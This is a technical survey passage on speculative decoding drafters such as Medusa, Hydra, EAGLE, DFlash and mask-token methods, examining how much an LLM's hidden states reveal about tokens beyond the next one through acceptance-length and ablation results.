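The 60% is about twice what Pal and colleagues' best linear probe achieved at offset 2, but this doesn't show that Vicuna's hidden states contain more information about later tokens than GPT-J's do. The Medusa heads were trained on far more examples and have a nonlinear step. They were also made for chat replies, which may be more predictable than the mixed text of the Pile. On the other hand, Pal and colleagues' filter on test positions should have made their test easier. Cai and colleagues don't state which text they tested on, or whether a correct guess had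 to match that text or the model's own choice. They also give no n-gram baseline.

To judge how close a head with 60% accuracy comes to the best possible marginal decoder, we need to know how well the full model could predict the second token without knowing the first. A later section makes this comparison.

### Why speed is a poor measure of information

Most results for draft heads are speedups. Cai and colleagues report speedups of over 2.2 times for Medusa-1 and 2.3 to 2.8 times for Medusa-2. With frozen weights, Vicuna-7B ran 2.18 times as fast as with ordinary decoding, and Vicuna-13B ran 2.33 times as fast. Joint training raised both figures to 2.83. In a comparison on Vicuna-33B, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) measured speedups for Medusa of about 1.9 to 2.2 times, depending on the test.

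Cai and colleagues also break the speedup down by technique:

| Technique added | Approximate speedup |
|---|---|
| Frozen model with heads, one guess per head | 1.5 |
| Tree of candidates | 1.9 |
| Optimised tree | 2.2 |
| Joint training of heads and model | 2.8 |

The first three rows describe heads trained on a frozen model. The increase from 1.5 to 2.2 came only from making better use of the heads' lower-ranked guesses, not from better heads or more information in the hidden state.

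A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Let $a_1$ be the probability that the system accepts a guess from the first head, $a_2$ the probability that it accepts one from the second head given that it accepted the first, and so on. Every pass yields one token from the model itself. It yields a second with probability $a_1$, a third with probability $a_1 a_2$, and so on. The average number of tokens per pass, called the acceptance length, is therefore

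$$1 + a_1 + a_1 a_2 + a_1 a_2 a_3 + \dots$$

The following three cases are illustrative and use the same three heads. Only the first head's 0.60 and 0.80 come from published figures, which are the approximate top-1 and top-5 accuracies above.

| How the system uses the heads | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess each, exact match | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.02 |
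| Several guesses each, exact match | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.70 |
| Several guesses each, lenient acceptance | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 3.09 |

Top-1 accuracy is the same in every row, yet the acceptance length rises by half.

The last row represents rules that accept guesses other than the model's first choice. Stern and colleagues tested such rules on their jointly trained translation models. Requiring an exact match gave at most 4.95 tokens per pass. Accepting any of the model's top two tokens raised this to 5.67, and accepting any of the top three raised it to 5.91. Translation quality fell slightly each time.

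Medusa's own lenient rule, typical acceptance, keeps a guess if the full model gives it a probability above

$$\min\left(\epsilon,\; \delta\, e^{-H}\right).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are fixed numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the values used in a later test of Medusa, the threshold is never above 0.09. Suppose that after "New" the model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.1. The entropy is about 0.33, so the second term is about 0.22 and the threshold is 0.09. "Jersey" is above the threshold, so the system would accept it, although an accuracy test would count it as wrong. If 50 tokens were equally likely, the threshold would fall to 0.006 and any of them would pass. In the blog post, Cai and colleagues report that typical acceptance made generation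 about 10% faster than exact matching on two creative tasks.

Information from outside the model can also raise acceptance. *Exploring and Improving Drafts in Blockwise Parallel Decoding* tested this with a table of counts for sequences of up to four tokens. The table shows which words generally follow others and contains no information about the hidden state. On a set of news summaries, checking 16 drafts at once gave 1.11 tokens per pass, and using the table to choose the 16 drafts raised this to 1.31.

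Even with one guess per head and exact matching, the heads' accuracies can't be determined from the acceptance length. Accuracies of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.49 give 2.02 tokens per pass, the same as the 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in the table. The acceptance length also depends on the mix of easy and hard text. If three heads are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the average is 2.18 tokens per pass. If instead each head is right 90% of the time in the half of passes that start in easy text, and 30% of the time in the half that start in hard text, its overall accuracy is still 60%. But the average rises to 2.43, because the heads are now more likely to be right in the same passes.

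Speed also depends on hardware and software. Cai and colleagues calculate the speedup by dividing the acceptance length by the time each pass takes relative to ordinary decoding. For Vicuna-7B with Medusa-2, this gives 3.47 / 1.22, or about 2.8. Their simulations suggest that the benefit shrinks, and may become a loss, when a server handles more than 32 texts at once, because the chip then has little spare capacity.

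Chen (2026), in *EntMTP*, remeasured Medusa on Vicuna-7B and found 2.87 tokens per pass on programming problems and 2.51 on school mathematics. The speedup was nevertheless larger on mathematics, at 2.59 times compared with 2.38 on programming. A speedup of 2.59 from 2.51 tokens per pass requires a pass with drafting to take less time than an ordinary one, so some of the gain must have come from something other than the extra tokens per pass, perhaps faster code.

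The published figures for Medusa-1 show that it is hard to infer accuracy from speedup. If the first head were right 60% of the time at the start of each pass, the version with one guess per head would produce at least 1.6 tokens per pass, and more if the later heads were ever right. Its speedup was about 1.5. The heads' running time could explain part of the gap, and the 60% and 1.5 figures may come from different text. The passes may also start at harder positions than average, because the system skips the positions inside each accepted run and often restarts just after a wrong guess.

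## EAGLE and Hydra: drafters that also see the tokens already drafted

Medusa's heads predict their tokens independently, so a draft can combine tokens from different continuations, as in "New Angeles". Using a tree of candidates reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hydra and EAGLE give the drafter the tokens it has drafted so far, which makes them conditional decoders.

### Hydra heads

Ankner and colleagues kept Medusa's layout and changed only what each head receives. In the notation used here, their $i$-th head computes

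$$\hat{p}_{t+i+1} = f_i(h_t,\; x_{t+1},\; \hat{x}_{t+2}, \dots, \hat{x}_{t+i}).$$

The full model has already chosen the token $x_{t+1}$, and the hats mark drafted tokens. Each head receives tokens as embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for them. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the first head receives the hidden state at "in" and the token "New", and should predict "York". The second head also receives the first head's guess. In the simplest version, each head concatenates these vectors and passes them through a network with one hidden layer.

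Ankner and colleagues trained Medusa and Hydra heads on the same ShareGPT conversations, using the same frozen Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They tested both on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, and accepted only exact matches. Hydra's acceptance length was up to 0.46 tokens longer, and it generated text about 1.1 times as fast as Medusa. Since the hidden states are identical, the gain must come from the drafted tokens supplied to Hydra's heads and the slightly larger heads that process them.

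The gain is modest compared with the 40-point gap in the city example. Medusa's tree probably recovers some of what independent guessing loses, and the gap is small wherever the next token is nearly certain.

An improved version, Hydra++, ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as Medusa. It has deeper heads, trained to match the model's probabilities instead of the text, and an extra attention layer that reads all the preceding positions. Ankner and colleagues added this layer because they doubted that the last token's hidden state contains enough information about the context. The model's own training doesn't require that state to contain it, since the model can attend to earlier positions again at the next step. Heads with the extra layer outperformed heads without it, which fits their doubt, but the layer's added computation could have helped by itself.

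### How EAGLE drafts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EAGLE*, draft hidden states first and tokens second. They use the last-layer states, which they call features. Suppose the full model has read "Madison Square Garden is located in" and chosen "New". The drafter then works as follows:

1. It takes the last-layer states at all positions from "Madison" to "in", which the full model has already computed.
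2. It pairs each state with the embedding of the *following* token. The state at "Madison" goes with "Square", and the state at "in" goes with "New".
3. A matrix compresses each pair to the length of one hidden state. A single transformer layer then attends to all the pairs and predicts the last-layer state at "New".
4. The model's own unembedding turns the predicted state into probabilities, and the drafter picks "York".
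5. The drafter appends the predicted state at "New", paired with "York", and repeats steps 3 and 4 to get "City".

From the second round on, the drafter has to use its own predicted states, because the full model has not yet run on the drafted tokens.

Training adjusts the compression matrix and the transformer layer, about 240 million weights for Vicuna-7B, and leaves the full model frozen. The loss has two terms:

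$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{SmoothL1}(h_{t+1}, \hat{h}_{t+1}) + 0.1\;\mathrm{CE}(p_{t+2}, \hat{p}_{t+2})$$

The first term measures the difference between the predicted state and the real one. It grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. The second term applies the unembedding to both states and takes the cross-entropy between the resulting next-token probabilities. It is typically about ten times as large as the first, so its weight is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also add random noise to the real states during training to prepare the drafter for errors in its own predictions.

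Pal and colleagues' hidden-state probe has the same target but receives only $h_t$, so when several next tokens are possible, its prediction has to be a compromise between the states they would produce. EAGLE's drafter also receives the chosen token, which together with the preceding text fully determines the next state. Any remaining error therefore comes from the drafter's limited size and training.

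### Removing one input at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested how much each input contributes by training drafters with nearly the same structure on different inputs. On MT-Bench with Vicuna-7B, a drafter that received only tokens made generation about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding. One that received only hidden states made it 1.9 times as fast, and one that received each state paired with the following token made it 2.8 times as fast. Pairing each state with its own token instead was only modestly faster than using states alone.

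EAGLE attributes the jump from 1.9 to 2.8 to the randomness of sampling, since the drafter has no information about the outcome unless it receives the sampled token. But these figures come from tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. $h_t$ then already determines the token, so supplying the token adds no information in principle.

The token may still help because, without it, the small drafter's one layer would have to work out both which of 32,000 tokens has the highest score and what usually follows that token. Training may also contribute. The standard EAGLE drafter learns from ShareGPT text, where the next word is often not Vicuna's first choice. If the states-only drafter learned from the same text, it learned to hedge between continuations even though the test contained no such uncertainty.

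The comparison most relevant to hidden states is between the speedups of 1.5 and 2.8. A drafter that predicts text token by token always has the newest token, so the main difference between these two drafters is whether they receive the full model's states. Their structures are so similar that each round should take about the same time, so their acceptance lengths should differ by roughly the same ratio as their speedups. The full EAGLE drafter averages 3.94 tokens per pass on this test, which would put the tokens-only drafter at about 2.1. One token per pass comes from the full model itself, so by this rough estimate the states raise the number of accepted drafted tokens from 1.1 to 2.9.

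### Acceptance rates by draft step

To measure accuracy without a tree, Zhang and colleagues also let the drafter make a single guess at each step. The table gives the percentage of these guesses that the full model accepted at temperature 0 on MT-Bench. Each figure counts only cases in which the full model had accepted all the earlier drafted tokens.

| Full model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
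|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 74 | 72 | 73 | 67 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 75 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 64 |

Step 1 predicts the token at offset 2 from the last real hidden state, and step 5 predicts the token at offset 6. The rates barely fall after step 2, but by step 5 the drafter has received five correct tokens that come after the last real state, and the passes that get that far are the easy ones. The rates therefore don't show that a hidden state predicts the sixth token almost as well as the third. Multiplying the rates for Vicuna-7B shows that all five guesses are right in only about 21% of passes.

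The rates also let us check the earlier formula for acceptance length. For Vicuna-7B, the products add up to 1 + 0.79 + 0.58 + 0.42 + 0.31 + 0.21 = 3.31 tokens per pass, close to the 3.20 that Zhang and colleagues measured without a tree.

They put Medusa's corresponding accuracy at about 0.6 and their own at about 0.8. This 20-point gap includes the effects of the supplied token, the attention to earlier positions and the larger drafter, so it doesn't measure any one of them alone.

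A similar drafter in *Make Every Draft Count* (2026) had acceptance rates of 91%, 80% and 70% over its first three steps. Variants of it show that token information matters most at the later steps, where the acceptance rate would fall faster without it.

### EAGLE-2 and EAGLE-3

*EAGLE-2* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) kept EAGLE's drafter and changed only the tree. EAGLE always used a tree of the same shape, even where one guess was enough. After "10+2=", the drafter predicts "1" as the next token with very high confidence, so EAGLE-2 uses its remaining guesses elsewhere. This works because the drafter's confidence is a good guide to whether the full model will accept a token. The full model accepted about 4% of tokens with a confidence below 0.05 and about 98% of those above 0.95. EAGLE-2 multiplies the confidences along each branch and keeps the tokens with the highest products.

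EAGLE-3 changes the drafter itself. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that EAGLE gained little from more training data, and they attributed this to the requirement that the drafter reproduce the model's hidden states. Only the drafted token matters, so they dropped the first term of the loss, which imposed that requirement.

Without the loss that trains it to predict hidden states, the drafter's output no longer has to resemble a real hidden state, yet the drafter takes that output as input at the second step. In EAGLE-3's tests, dropping this loss raised acceptance of the first drafted token but made acceptance of the second very low. EAGLE-3 fixed this with "training-time test", which runs the drafter for several steps during training, on its own outputs, so that it learns to work with them.

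This change also freed them to use other layers. EAGLE-3 records a low, a middle and a high layer's hidden state at each position, joins the three vectors, and compresses them to the length of one. The ablation with Llama-3.1-8B as the full model gave these acceptance lengths:

| Drafter | MT-Bench | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-2 | 4.05 | 4.24 |
| Without the demand to reproduce hidden states | 5.37 | 5.22 |
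| Also with low, middle and high layers | 6.13 | 6.23 |

The first step may have changed more than the loss. The figures in the top and bottom rows match those in the paper's main comparison, where EAGLE-3 had about eight times as much training data as EAGLE and a deeper tree. Li and colleagues don't specify the data or the tree for the middle row. If the other settings stayed the same, the second step changed only the drafter's input, and its result suggests that lower layers contain something useful to the drafter that is hard to extract from the last layer. They never tested the drafter without any hidden states.

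They argue that last-layer states are inherently limited to the next token, since a full-rank unembedding gives every state its own set of next-token scores. But this premise shows only that a state and its scores contain the same information, and small differences among thousands of scores could still carry information about later tokens. A later section compares layers in this respect.

The same paper compares several drafters on Vicuna-13B, using MT-Bench at temperature 0:

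| Drafter | Hidden states received | Tokens received | Acceptance length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, Vicuna-68M | none | whole text and draft | 2.27 |
| Medusa | last layer, one position | none | 2.59 |
| Hydra | last layer | those after the state | 3.65 |
| EAGLE | last layer, all positions | whole text and draft | 3.98 |
| EAGLE-2 | last layer, all positions | whole text and draft | 4.83 |
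| EAGLE-3 | three layers, all positions | whole text and draft | 6.65 |

Hydra's lead over Medusa is more than twice as large here as in Ankner and colleagues' test of the basic Hydra heads, perhaps because the released weights are for Hydra++. EAGLE-2's 0.85-token lead over EAGLE comes entirely from a better tree. The separate model is a poor control for the effect of hidden states, because it has only 68 million parameters and drafts a single sequence rather than a tree.

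### DFlash and other drafters of 2026

EAGLE-3 still drafts one token at a time, so its drafter has to be small. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) instead fills in a whole block at once. The block typically has 16 positions. The first contains the newest token from the full model, and the other 15 contain a placeholder called a mask token. A five-layer drafter replaces all the masks with draft tokens in one pass. This approach, called block diffusion, comes from language models that generate text by filling in masked positions.

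DFlash compresses the hidden states from five layers of the frozen full model into one vector for each position in the preceding text. Every layer of the drafter can attend to these vectors, whereas EAGLE-3 supplies such vectors only at the drafter's input. In tests on Qwen3-4B with blocks of eight tokens, giving every layer access raised the acceptance length on GSM8K from 3.5 to 4.2. Both versions used the same hidden states, so a drafter can score low simply because it uses them poorly.

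A DFlash drafter receives one correct token and then predicts the rest in parallel. The positions exchange information through attention, but none of them receives the token that another one finally chooses. The problem of mismatched halves therefore returns from the second drafted token onwards. Chen and colleagues also built a version that drafts token by token with the same access to the hidden states, which shows roughly what the missing tokens cost:

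| Test | Token by token | Whole block at once |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| MT-Bench | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The token-by-token version also uses more computation, since it runs once per drafted token. Parallel drafting was still faster overall, reaching 3.3 times ordinary speed on GSM8K, compared with 2.4 times for the token-by-token version.

Later work tries to recover the lost tokens without drafting one by one. *Draft in Parallel, Condition Through Depth* (2026) passes information between neighbouring draft positions inside the drafter. Removing its two mechanisms for this lowered the acceptance length by 8.8% to 10.7%. *DRelay* (2026) repairs a parallel draft using the candidates at other positions. Its acceptance length was 7.58 with those candidates and 7.16 without them.

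Other successors use more of the full model's states. In AngelSlim's *DFlare*, each drafter layer learns its own mixture of the full model's layers. DFlash is in commercial use. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) reports that a version of Xiaomi's MiMo model uses it to generate over 1,000 tokens per second.

### The same kind of drafter without hidden states

Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer block-diffusion drafter for Qwen3-4B that receives no hidden states from the full model. The table compares the acceptance lengths from *DFlash* for this drafter and the standard one, at temperature 0. MATH-500 and AIME25 are sets of competition mathematics problems. The last column gives the drafted tokens accepted without hidden states as a share of those accepted with them, after subtracting the one token per pass that the full model supplies.

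| Test | With hidden states | Without | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.53 | 3.38 | 43% |
| MATH-500 | 7.84 | 4.61 | 53% |
| AIME25 | 7.27 | 4.07 | 49% |

A small network trained on mathematical answers can therefore predict about half of the accepted drafted tokens without access to the full model's hidden states. Adding the hidden states roughly doubles the number of accepted tokens, an effect in the same direction as in EAGLE's comparison of inputs.

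The true effect may be smaller, because the two columns may differ in more than the hidden states. The standard drafter was trained on about 800,000 samples, while most of the paper's ablations used 100,000, and the paper does not give the number for the drafter without hidden states. In another ablation, a five-layer drafter with hidden states and 100,000 samples reached 5.99 on MATH-500. If the drafter without hidden states, which reached 4.61, had the same training and full model, the gap would be 1.4 tokens instead of 3.2.

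Acceptance length also depends on the style of the answers. When Qwen3-4B writes out long reasoning before it answers, the standard drafter's acceptance length on AIME25 drops from 7.27 to 5.54. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether Qwen3-4B wrote out such reasoning when they tested the drafter without hidden states.

*PARD-2* (2026) takes an existing parallel drafter and adds the full model's hidden states to its input. Acceptance length rose on all three benchmarks, with larger gains on reasoning and programming. During training, a random gate sometimes switches the hidden states off so that the drafter does not come to depend on them. A drafter trained this way would allow a cleaner test of the hidden states' effect, since the same weights could run with and without them.

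### What the difference says about one hidden state

Chen and colleagues explain DFlash's results by the idea that a large model's hidden states implicitly contain information about several future tokens. Their comparison is consistent with this but does not require it. The full model computes its hidden states from text that the drafter can also read, so they contain nothing about the continuation that the text does not:

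$$p(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, h_1, \dots, h_t) = p(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The full model's hidden states give the drafter the results of computation already done. The full model may have begun to compute the later tokens, or it may only have determined what the text is about, which variable a symbol refers to, or how far a calculation has progressed. Any of these would reduce the work left for a small drafter and raise its acceptance length.

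Hidden states from many positions contribute to the gain as well. *Performance-Driven Policy Optimization for Speculative Decoding with Adaptive Windowing* (2026) spells out what a drafter of the EAGLE family conditions on. Adapted to the notation used here, and with $h$ standing for all the layers that the drafter uses, its prediction has the form

$$\hat{p}(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t+1},\; \hat{x}_{t+2}, \dots, \hat{x}_{t+k-1},\; h_1, \dots, h_t,\; \hat{h}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{h}_{t+k-2}).$$

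If "Madison Square Garden" appears 50 tokens before the end of the text, an EAGLE drafter can attend directly to the hidden states at those words, so its success would not show that the last hidden state contains anything about the phrase.

The drafter's own knowledge also depends on its training data. In *TAPS*, Zbib, Bazzi and colleagues (2026) trained two EAGLE-2 drafters of identical design for a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on 70,000 chat examples and the other on 70,000 mathematical ones. The chat drafter's acceptance length was 3.57 on MT-Bench and 3.81 on MATH-500, while the mathematics drafter's was 2.54 on MT-Bench and 5.28 on MATH-500. Both drafters served the same full model, so the difference must come from what each drafter learned. Each may have learned typical phrasing in its field, or how to make better use of the hidden states that texts in that field produce.

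In their work on EAGLE-2, Li and colleagues similarly found that Medusa, Hydra and both versions of EAGLE had shorter acceptance lengths on factual questions and summaries than on other tasks, while the separate small model did not. They suggest that the small model benefited from general pretraining, whereas the others were trained only on conversations. If so, access to the full model's hidden states did not make up for the missing knowledge.

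Basic Hydra heads come closest to testing what can be decoded from one hidden state, because each receives a single last-layer state and a few tokens. Retraining them with that state blanked out would show how well they predict from the tokens alone. In their ablations, Ankner and colleagues instead varied the training target, the noise and the architecture.

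## How much of the model's own knowledge of the second token heads recover

The first Medusa head on Vicuna was right about 60% of the time at offset 2. How good that is depends on how often the full model could have guessed the second token without knowing the token in between. If it could have done so 62% of the time, the head recovered nearly everything, but if it could have reached 80%, the head missed a good deal. Cai and colleagues don't report this figure for Vicuna, but Mehra and colleagues measured it for four smaller models and trained heads on them.

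### Marginalisation step by step

A language model doesn't output a prediction for offset 2 directly. It can, however, supply everything needed for the sum introduced earlier: the probability of each possible next token, and the probability of the second token after each one. Computing this sum is called marginalisation. Suppose the model predicts "New" with probability 0.6, "Los" with 0.3 and "San" with 0.095, and spreads the remaining 0.005 over all other tokens. The calculation then goes as follows:

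1. Keep the most probable candidates for the next token until they cover 99% of the probability. Here, three are enough.
2. Append each candidate to the text in turn and run the model again. Each run gives a distribution for the second token. After "New", say, "York" has probability 0.9.
3. Multiply each distribution by its candidate's probability and add up the results. "York" gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
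4. Rescale the sums so that they add up to 1. "York" ends up with 0.54 / 0.995, or about 0.543.

Without the 99% cut-off, the model would have to run once for every token in its vocabulary, and offset 3 would require a run for every pair of tokens. Even with the cut-off, the method was so slow that Mehra and colleagues could test it on only a few texts.

Marginalisation uses no token after position $t$, so it has the same information as a marginal decoder that can read the whole text. It uses far more computation, because all the model's layers process every candidate. The result measures what the model can work out about the second token, which may be much more than any hidden state at position $t$ contains. A head trained on real text could in principle do better, by avoiding some of the errors that marginalisation inherits from the model's probabilities.

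### Heads and full model on the same test

Mehra and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. They replaced each model's last transformer layer with two heads, each a transformer layer with the same structure. Both heads take the output of the layer below as input. The first head starts as a copy of the original last layer and predicts the next token. The second starts from random weights and predicts the token at offset 2. Both use the model's own unembedding, which is kept frozen along with all the layers below the heads (the backbone).

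These heads are transformer layers, so unlike Medusa's heads, they can attend to the hidden states of the whole text so far. Their accuracy therefore depends on more than the hidden state at $t$, and a similar head restricted to that state would probably score lower.

The task was translation from German to English. Mehra and colleagues trained the heads on 200,000 sentence pairs and tested them on the last 20 tokens of 50 translations, or 1,000 tokens in all. A prediction counted as correct if the token in the reference translation was among the top five. The accuracies at offset 2, in percent, were:

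| Model | Full model, by marginalisation | Head on frozen backbone | Gap in points | Head's score as a share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 68.2 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 73% |
| Pythia 1B | 73.0 | 59.0 | 14.0 | 81% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 76.0 | 57.3 | 18.7 | 75% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 77.7 | 60.7 | 17.0 | 78% |

The gap of 14 to 19 points doesn't close as the models grow. With 1,000 test tokens, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, and probably more, since tokens from the same sentence tend to be easy or hard together. The differences between the four gaps could therefore be due to chance, but the gap itself is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

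The last column overstates how much the heads recover, because some tokens are easy to guess and Mehra and colleagues report no unigram baseline to subtract. If that baseline scored 20%, the 1B head would recover 39 of the 53 points above it, or 74% instead of 81%. For the 410M head, the share would fall from 73% to 62%.

### The effect of fine-tuning

The comparison is also uneven because Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned each full model on the translation task before marginalising, but not the backbones under the heads. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each system translates. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each chosen one the product of two much thinner trained matrices.

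The next-token scores show roughly how large this part is. The first head, on the frozen backbone, was right 79.8% to 85.6% of the time, depending on the model, while the fine-tuned models were right 82.7% to 88.1% of the time. The difference was at most about three points.

The drop from freezing the backbone could be larger at offset 2, because marginalisation combines two predictions and fine-tuning improves both. If it were twice as large, a gap of roughly 8 to 15 points would remain, though the doubling is a guess. A fairer comparison would need no further training. The frozen backbone and its trained first head already form a next-token model, and marginalising over that model's predictions would show what can be worked out from the same frozen backbone that the second head reads.

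### Whether the last layers discard the information

Mehra and colleagues suggest that the backbone specialises in the next token and has probably discarded information about later tokens by the time the heads read its hidden state. As evidence, they applied the unembedding to each layer's hidden states, as the logit lens does, and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the model's final ones. In the larger models, the probabilities were close to the final ones well before the last layer.

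This shows that the larger models settle on the next token early. Their states may still carry information about later tokens, which EAGLE-3's argument about last-layer states doesn't rule out either. The heads can also attend to every earlier position. If the states they read still identify the text when taken together, those states contain everything needed to predict the second token, because the marginalised prediction depends only on the text. The backbone could then have lost, at most, intermediate results in a form that a single layer can use.

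*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) has evidence against a simple trade-off between predicting the next token and predicting later ones. It compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version that LayerSkip's developers had fine-tuned to predict the next token from its shallow layers as well. Linear maps followed by the model's frozen output head predicted the next three tokens from each layer's hidden state. The predictions were more accurate on the fine-tuned version for all three tokens, though its advantage shrank with distance. More specialisation in the next token therefore came with better predictions of later ones. The bigram shortcut may explain part of the improvement on later tokens, since a state from which "New" is easier to read also makes "York" easier to guess.

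Other results suggest that the two tasks do compete. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that process an extra token after every input token. The states at the extra token predict the next token, while later positions mostly read the states at the real one. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.458 to 2.390. A variant that added the extra token without separating the roles reached 2.410, so the separation accounts for 0.020 of the improvement and the extra computation for the other 0.048. But these losses are for the next token, so they don't show how much a standard model's states reveal about the second.

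### Whether the heads are too small or poorly trained

The second head starts from random weights and sees the training data only once, in about 3,100 updates of 64 sentences each. The learning rate listed for the 2.8B model is 25 times lower than for the two smallest models. If this isn't a misprint, the 2.8B model's head may have barely finished learning, although it still scored highest of the four. Mehra and colleagues suggest trying heads with more than one layer.

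The training target may be a further handicap. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, splits the error signal that a head receives into two parts. Let $p$ be the head's probabilities for a token and $q$ the probabilities that the model itself computes for the same token once it has read everything before it. Let $x$ be a vector with a 1 for the token that actually occurred and 0 elsewhere. With $U$ as the unembedding, the gradient at the head's output vector is

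$$U^\top (p - x) = U^\top (p - q) + U^\top (q - x).$$

The first part trains the head to match the model's own prediction. The second depends on which token happened to come next in the text, which makes much of it noise. Dropping the second part made speculative decoding faster at every size Teoh tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but the heads predicted later text better only at 689 million parameters and above. Teoh trained the heads and the models together from scratch, so the benefit could differ for a head on a frozen model.

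Even this cleaner target leaves some noise for a marginal head, because $q$ depends on a token that the head doesn't receive, so the head has to learn the average over many texts. One could instead train it on the marginalised distribution, where that token is already averaged out. If this closed the gap, the original training was the cause; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the head's size or its input states.

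### Whether one layer can do the work

Marginalisation runs every candidate next token through the entire model. The head has only one layer to find the likely next tokens, predict what follows each, and weight the results. This limitation would produce a gap between the two even if the backbone had discarded nothing and the training were perfect.

Weighing the candidates is unlikely to be the main obstacle by itself. Mehra and colleagues found that larger models need fewer candidates to cover 99% of the probability, which makes the sum simpler, yet the gap doesn't shrink with size. The head more plausibly lacks the layers of processing that follow a candidate. Scores for the positions where a single candidate covers 99% would help settle this, because marginalisation there takes one extra run, with no sum to approximate. If the heads still trailed at those positions, the missing layers would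 be the better explanation.

A method called Hidden Transfer restores some of those layers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Decoding via Hidden Transfer for Lossless Large Language Model Acceleration*, trained a linear map from a hidden state at position $t$ to an estimate of the same layer's state at position $t+1$. The estimate then passes through the model's remaining layers like an ordinary hidden state, and the unembedding turns the result into a prediction for offset 2.

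On LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, this method predicted the model's own later tokens more accurately than Medusa heads trained on the same conversations. The estimated state became more similar to the real one as it passed through the layers, so the model's own computation was correcting it. Those layers also let the estimate attend to the rest of the text, so the better accuracy could come from that access, from the additional processing, or from both.

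Mehra and colleagues also trained the backbone together with the heads, and in one version gave the heads a weighted sum of all its layers. The smallest gaps were still 9 to 12 points, and those heads received altered hidden states. Limited computation in the head fits these results best, though a better training procedure might recover part of the gap. The claim that the information is gone from the hidden state has the weakest support.

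### Mask tokens

A prediction can use all of the model's layers without a separate run of the model for each candidate. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) append up to eight placeholders, called mask tokens, to the text. If the text is "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" at "in" as usual. It should predict "York" at the first mask and "City" at the second.

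They started from the observation that an ordinary model can already do this to a small extent. When they appended meaningless placeholders to "what is two plus two?", the tokens of "two plus two equals four" ranked among the model's 200 most probable at the right positions. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is one example and several of the answer's words are in the question.

To improve the predictions, they trained adapters for Tulu3-8B, an open chat model based on Llama 3. The adapters are LoRA matrices with a switch:

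$$y = Wx + g\,ABx$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's frozen weight matrices, $x$ is its input, and $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices. The switch $g$ is 1 at mask positions and 0 elsewhere, so the hidden states of the real text stay unchanged. One of the training losses pulls the final state at each mask towards the state the model would compute there if it had the real token. EAGLE uses the same target.

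With one mask, as with a single extra head in blockwise parallel decoding, the number of tokens per pass gives the accuracy at offset 2. The guess was right in 67% of passes on average over 13 test sets, with 86% on programming problems, 84% on school mathematics and only 48% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. These scores are for a conditional decoder, in which a small extra network chooses each drafted token and receives the token before it. Here that is the model's actual next token, which the heads of Mehra and colleagues did not receive.

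Without the extra network, adapters as small as rank 1, where $A$ has one column and $B$ has one row, still gave a reasonable speedup. Samragh and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained model already contains substantial knowledge of future tokens.

The small adapters do show that the model needs little adjustment to predict "York" without reading "New". They don't show that the hidden state at "in" contained "York". A mask is an extra position, where the model computes a new hidden state in every layer and can attend to "Madison Square Garden" each time. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add:

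| Method | What the prediction for offset 2 can draw on | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa head | last-layer state at $t$ | a small network |
| Head of Mehra and colleagues | states below the last layer, all positions | one transformer layer |
| Hidden Transfer | one middle-layer state at $t$, then all positions | the model's remaining layers |
| Mask token | all positions, in every layer | the whole model, once |
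| Marginalisation | the text plus each candidate | the whole model, once per candidate |

An additional position can improve a prediction by adding computation, even without new information. In experiments by Monea and colleagues, the variant that only added a step before each prediction had a lower loss than the standard model at every size. They trained those models with the extra step from the start, whereas Tulu3-8B had to adapt to it later.

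*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) gets a modest result from frozen models without adapters or any other training. Its mask is the average of the prompt's word embeddings, updated slightly as the text grows. On Llama 3.1 8B with one mask, checking the top four candidates gave 1.42 tokens per pass, 14 candidates gave 1.62, and 29 gave 1.73. The second token was therefore among the top four in about 42% of passes and among the top 29 in about 73%. These are marginal predictions, because the mask doesn't receive the next token. There was also no trained module that could have learned token pairs, though the model itself has learned many.

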